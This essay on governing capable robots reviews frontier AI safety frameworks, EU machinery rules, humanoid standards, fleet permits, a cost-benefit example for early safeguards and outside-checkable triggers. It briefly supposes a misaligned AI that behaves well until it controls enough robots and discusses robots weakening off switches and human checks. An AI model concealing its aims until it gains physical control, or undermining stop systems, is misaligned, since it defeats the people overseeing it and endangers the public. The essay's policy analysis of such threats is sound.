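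Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) comes closest to covering robots. One of its thresholds applies to AI that can automate or dramatically speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as energy, robotics, weapons and AI itself. For now, Anthropic evaluates models only on AI research, partly because it is easier to assess and could speed up progress on all the other threats. This makes sense if capable robots will arrive soon after AI can do research, but a model could become good at controlling robots without being able to replace a research team.

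OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers one way a model could act in the physical world. A model would cross the framework's highest biological threshold if it could make a dangerous agent without human intervention when connected to laboratory equipment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has no threshold for robots, even though the company develops models to control them.

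| Company | Version | Thresholds | Embodied capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3.4, July 2026 | Chemical and biological weapons; misaligned AI in high-stakes settings; automated research | Robotics research named but not yet evaluated |
| OpenAI | 2, April 2025 | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | Only through laboratory equipment |
| Google DeepMind | 3.1, April 2026 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear; cyber; harmful manipulation; AI research and misalignment | None |

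In May 2026 OpenAI added its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which describes how the company meets its legal obligations. The main risks it covers include manipulation and loss of control, but not robots.

A reasonable argument for leaving robots out of the capabilities OpenAI tracks is that harm from a robot workforce might build up slowly enough for people to step in. OpenAI tracks a capability only if the harm it could cause is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. But it also keeps a list of capabilities that need more research, including some that cause no direct harm but could undermine its safeguards against other risks. Embodied capability would fit well on that list, since capable robots could make off switches and human workers less effective as checks on AI.

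Even a well-chosen threshold may give little warning. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out that Astra, an upcoming model, had critical cyber capabilities. It had reached that conclusion the night before, after a few days of test results. A month later, GPT-6 Astra also proved able to control robots, which none of OpenAI's thresholds covers.

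### Rules that already cover robots

The EU has detailed rules for robots, but the part about AI is unfinished. The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, according to IBF Solutions. Robots with high-risk AI would also have had to meet the requirements of the EU's AI Act directly, but an amending law changed this. That law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

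Under the amended rules, the European Commission must write equivalent AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI* notes that this change was proposed at short notice and long remained contentious. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* points out that the change's effect will depend on what the Commission writes. Until the new requirements apply, possibly for a year and a half, companies can sell robots in Europe under general machine-safety rules without binding requirements for high-risk AI.

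The Machinery Regulation relies heavily on accident records. When the Commission decides which kinds of machine need stricter checks, it must consider known accidents, near misses and at least four years of injury data. This works well for saws and presses, but a new kind of robot has no such record. If a misaligned AI system behaved well until it controlled enough robots, its record would show no accidents before then. The Commission can also require stricter checks when methods for assessing a new technology's risks are uncertain, which would help if it used that power early.

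The rules cover some deliberate harm. iTeh Standards notes that manufacturers must protect machines against malicious interference that affects safety. The European Union's amending law also lists unpredictable behaviour and attacks by third parties among the risks that the AI Act's high-risk requirements address. These provisions could apply to hacked robots and some misaligned ones. They do much less to stop an owner from using a working robot to hurt people, or from using robots to replace guards who might refuse orders. The Machinery Regulation also excludes weapons and machines designed for the military or police.

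Standards for humanoids also focus on accidents. Cutting the power makes most machines safe, but a humanoid that loses power may fall on someone. The International Organization for Standardization has therefore been working on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that have to keep their balance. This also complicates the plan to switch robots off, because a humanoid may need working control software to stop safely.

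China's industry ministry has set up a committee on standards for humanoid robots and embodied AI, and a national framework published in early 2026 covers safety and ethics. Such a framework mainly organises the standards that experts still have to write, and it doesn't limit how many robots one owner may control.

Permits for driverless cars are closer to what oversight of a large robot fleet would need. California issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and public use. In October 2023, about three weeks after the Cruise accident, the state suspended the company's driverless permits, which took its whole driverless fleet off public roads there. A permit for humanoid fleets could work the same way, and regulators could also suspend it before anyone got hurt if a company lost control of its software.

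### When starting now is worth the cost

Suppose a safeguard takes four years to build, such as an independent system for stopping every large robot fleet in a country. Three forecasters put the chance that capable robots will arrive within those four years at 10%, 30% and 60%. All the other figures in this example are illustrative too:

- The safeguard costs $100 million.
- Each year with capable robots but no safeguard causes $150 million of expected harm.
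- If the robots arrive within four years, they are equally likely to arrive at any point in that time.
- If they don't, the technology will have changed so much that the whole $100 million is wasted.

The last assumption is deliberately harsh on starting early, since some of the work would probably still be useful.

A government that waits for the robots before it starts will spend four years without the safeguard. If it starts now and the robots arrive within four years, it will spend two years without it on average. Starting now therefore avoids $300 million of harm if the robots arrive in that time, and wastes $100 million if they don't. With p as the chance that they do, starting now is worth it if

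p × $300 million > (1 − p) × $100 million

Starting now breaks even at p = 25%. It loses $60 million on average by the first forecaster's estimate, and gains $20 million by the second's and $140 million by the third's.

The three forecasters disagree about what to do only because a year without the safeguard would cost between about $33 million and $450 million. All three should start now if the cost is above that range and wait if it is below. Planners should therefore estimate the harm before they argue about the date. OpenAI's definition of severe harm includes hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Even a 1% chance per year of losing $100 billion is an expected loss of $1 billion a year, which would make starting now worthwhile at any probability above about 5%.

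#### What an average hides

The three probabilities average 33%, which favours starting now. Averaging is a sound way to decide if planners trust the forecasters equally and have to choose between starting now and waiting for the robots.

Averaging the three forecasters' dates would be a mistake. If each forecaster thinks the robots have the same chance of arriving every year until they do, the median dates are about 26, 8 and 3 years away. On average, these forecasts give a one-in-three chance that the robots will arrive within four years. But a planner who relied on the average date, 12 years away, might wait eight years to start a four-year project.

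Using only the average probability also leaves out plans that change as evidence comes in. Suppose the first year of work costs $25 million and planners will learn after a year which forecaster was right. The table shows the average gain or loss in millions of dollars, compared with waiting for the robots to arrive.

| Plan | If 10% is right | If 30% is right | If 60% is right | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
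| Start now and finish | −60 | +20 | +140 | +33 |
| Wait a year, then start if it is worth it | 0 | 0 | +61 | +20 |
| Start now, but stop after a year if 10% is right | about −25 | +20 | +140 | about +45 |

Waiting a year is worse than starting now because a later start avoids less harm, which raises the break-even chance from 25% to 37%. The best plan is to start now and be willing to stop. In practice, a year of evidence would only shift the odds, so being able to stop would help less. Stopping can also be hard once a project has staff and supporters.

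### Three responses to wide uncertainty

Governments can prepare for the earliest dates that serious forecasters consider reasonably likely. This makes sense for safeguards that take years to build and for harms that can't be undone. But early dates for robots have often been wrong, and if a government announced an emergency every few years, people might ignore a real one.

A second response is to agree on triggers, which are measurements that set off a particular action when they reach a certain level. Planners then don't have to pay for everything in advance, but triggers work only if they give enough time to respond.

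Some measures are useful whatever the date. Power companies can keep manual controls and staff who know how to use them. Fleet owners can put stop systems on a separate network, and automated laboratories can check what their customers order. These measures also protect against human criminals, so they would be worth having even if capable robots never arrived. They may not be enough later, since manual controls help only while people are there to use them.

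Scenarios can help test any of these plans. The Government Office for Science designed its scenarios for situations in which even the range of possible outcomes is unknown, and it gives them no probabilities. In its slowest scenario for 2030, AI-guided robots do repetitive jobs in controlled places such as factories, while in its fastest they handle complex tasks in many industries. A safeguard that works only in the slowest scenario is a poor choice if one that also works in the fastest costs about the same.

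*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026) considers physical manipulation and robotic intelligence separately from skills such as language and problem solving, but in its scenarios robots and mental abilities improve together. Planners could use the separate categories to test a future in which software is very capable but robots are still clumsy, or one in which robots suddenly catch up.

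The three responses work best together. Governments can first adopt the measures that are useful whenever the technology arrives, and start early on the safeguards that take longest to put in place if the expected harm justifies it. Triggers are best suited to restrictions that would be expensive to impose too soon.

### Triggers that outsiders could check

The levels in this table are examples, and governments would have to adjust them as they learned more.

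| Measurement | Example of a trigger | Response | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success in unseen places | Outside testers see 95% success on 500 ordinary jobs in unfamiliar homes and workplaces | Test new models for misuse and sabotage before sale | Household chores are a poor guide to mining or repairing power stations |
| Hours without intervention | A commercial fleet averages 1,000 working hours between human interventions | Require an independent way to stop the fleet | A company could keep people involved just to stay below the limit |
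| Annual output | Factories make 1 million general-purpose robots in a year | Require permits for large fleets | Many of the robots may be able to do very little |
| Robots making robots | Human work per robot, across the whole supply chain, falls by 90% | Inspect factories and limit those that run without people | Ordinary automation also reduces human work |

The fourth measurement has to include suppliers because final assembly already needs few people. Denain and Rivière's staffing estimates imply 8 to 24 hours of work per robot, assuming each worker works 2,000 hours a year. The amount of human work needed to make gears, generate electricity and mine metals would better show how much the industry still depends on people.

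Choosing a trigger level for annual output is difficult because the right level can depend on the same disputed growth forecasts that the trigger was supposed to replace. Suppose a government wants four years' warning before factories reach 10 million robots a year. If output doubles every six months, the trigger has to be about 39,000 a year, which humanoid makers have already passed. If it doubles every 14 months, as IDC's forecast implies, the trigger can be about 930,000.

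Google DeepMind's "alert thresholds" are a useful example of early warning, meant to signal that an AI model may reach a critical level before the next full assessment. The company can then prepare a response, or move the threshold if the danger is still distant. Governments could use similar alerts for robots, but an outside body should decide when to move them. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a critique of the company's framework, objects that it relies on internal judgement with limited outside accountability.

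#### False alarms and other objections

A trigger can be useful even if it is often wrong. Suppose a test comes out positive in 90% of cases when capable robots are less than four years away, and in 20% of cases when they are not. The three forecasters would revise their estimates as follows:

| Chance before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 33% | 1% |
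| 30% | 66% | 5% |
| 60% | 87% | 16% |

In the worked example, starting now is worthwhile if the probability is above 25%. All three forecasters would therefore start after a positive result and wait after a negative one, although they would still disagree about the odds. The first forecaster would start even while expecting two out of three positive results to be false alarms. This assumes that the result is available immediately and that the test is this accurate, although nobody has shown such accuracy for any robot test.

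Judging whether a model has crossed a threshold can also become harder as models improve. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automated AI research, but called the necessary assessments "more subjective than we would like". Counting factory output or human interventions is less subjective, provided companies have to report the figures and inspectors can check them.

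Companies can also weaken their commitments. According to GovAI, Anthropic originally promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Its current policy separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and commits it to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead. A company that stopped alone might fall behind less careful ones. That risk is a good argument for putting triggers in law, where they also apply to competitors.

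The strongest objection to strict triggers is that they could stop useful robots from working. If a false alarm kept a million robots idle for a year, and each would have produced $10,000 more than it cost to run, the loss would be $10 billion, or 100 times the cost of the safeguard in the worked example. This figure doesn't fully capture the loss to people who needed a robot's help to get out of bed. Early triggers should therefore lead to tests, reporting and preparation, while restrictions should require much stronger evidence and apply first to large fleets and sensitive sites.

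Triggers adopted in only one country would have limited effect. Chinese companies ship almost all of the world's humanoids, so American or European rules couldn't directly limit production. Governments outside China could still decide which fleets may operate on their own territory, but they would need China's cooperation to inspect the factories where robots might first start building other robots.
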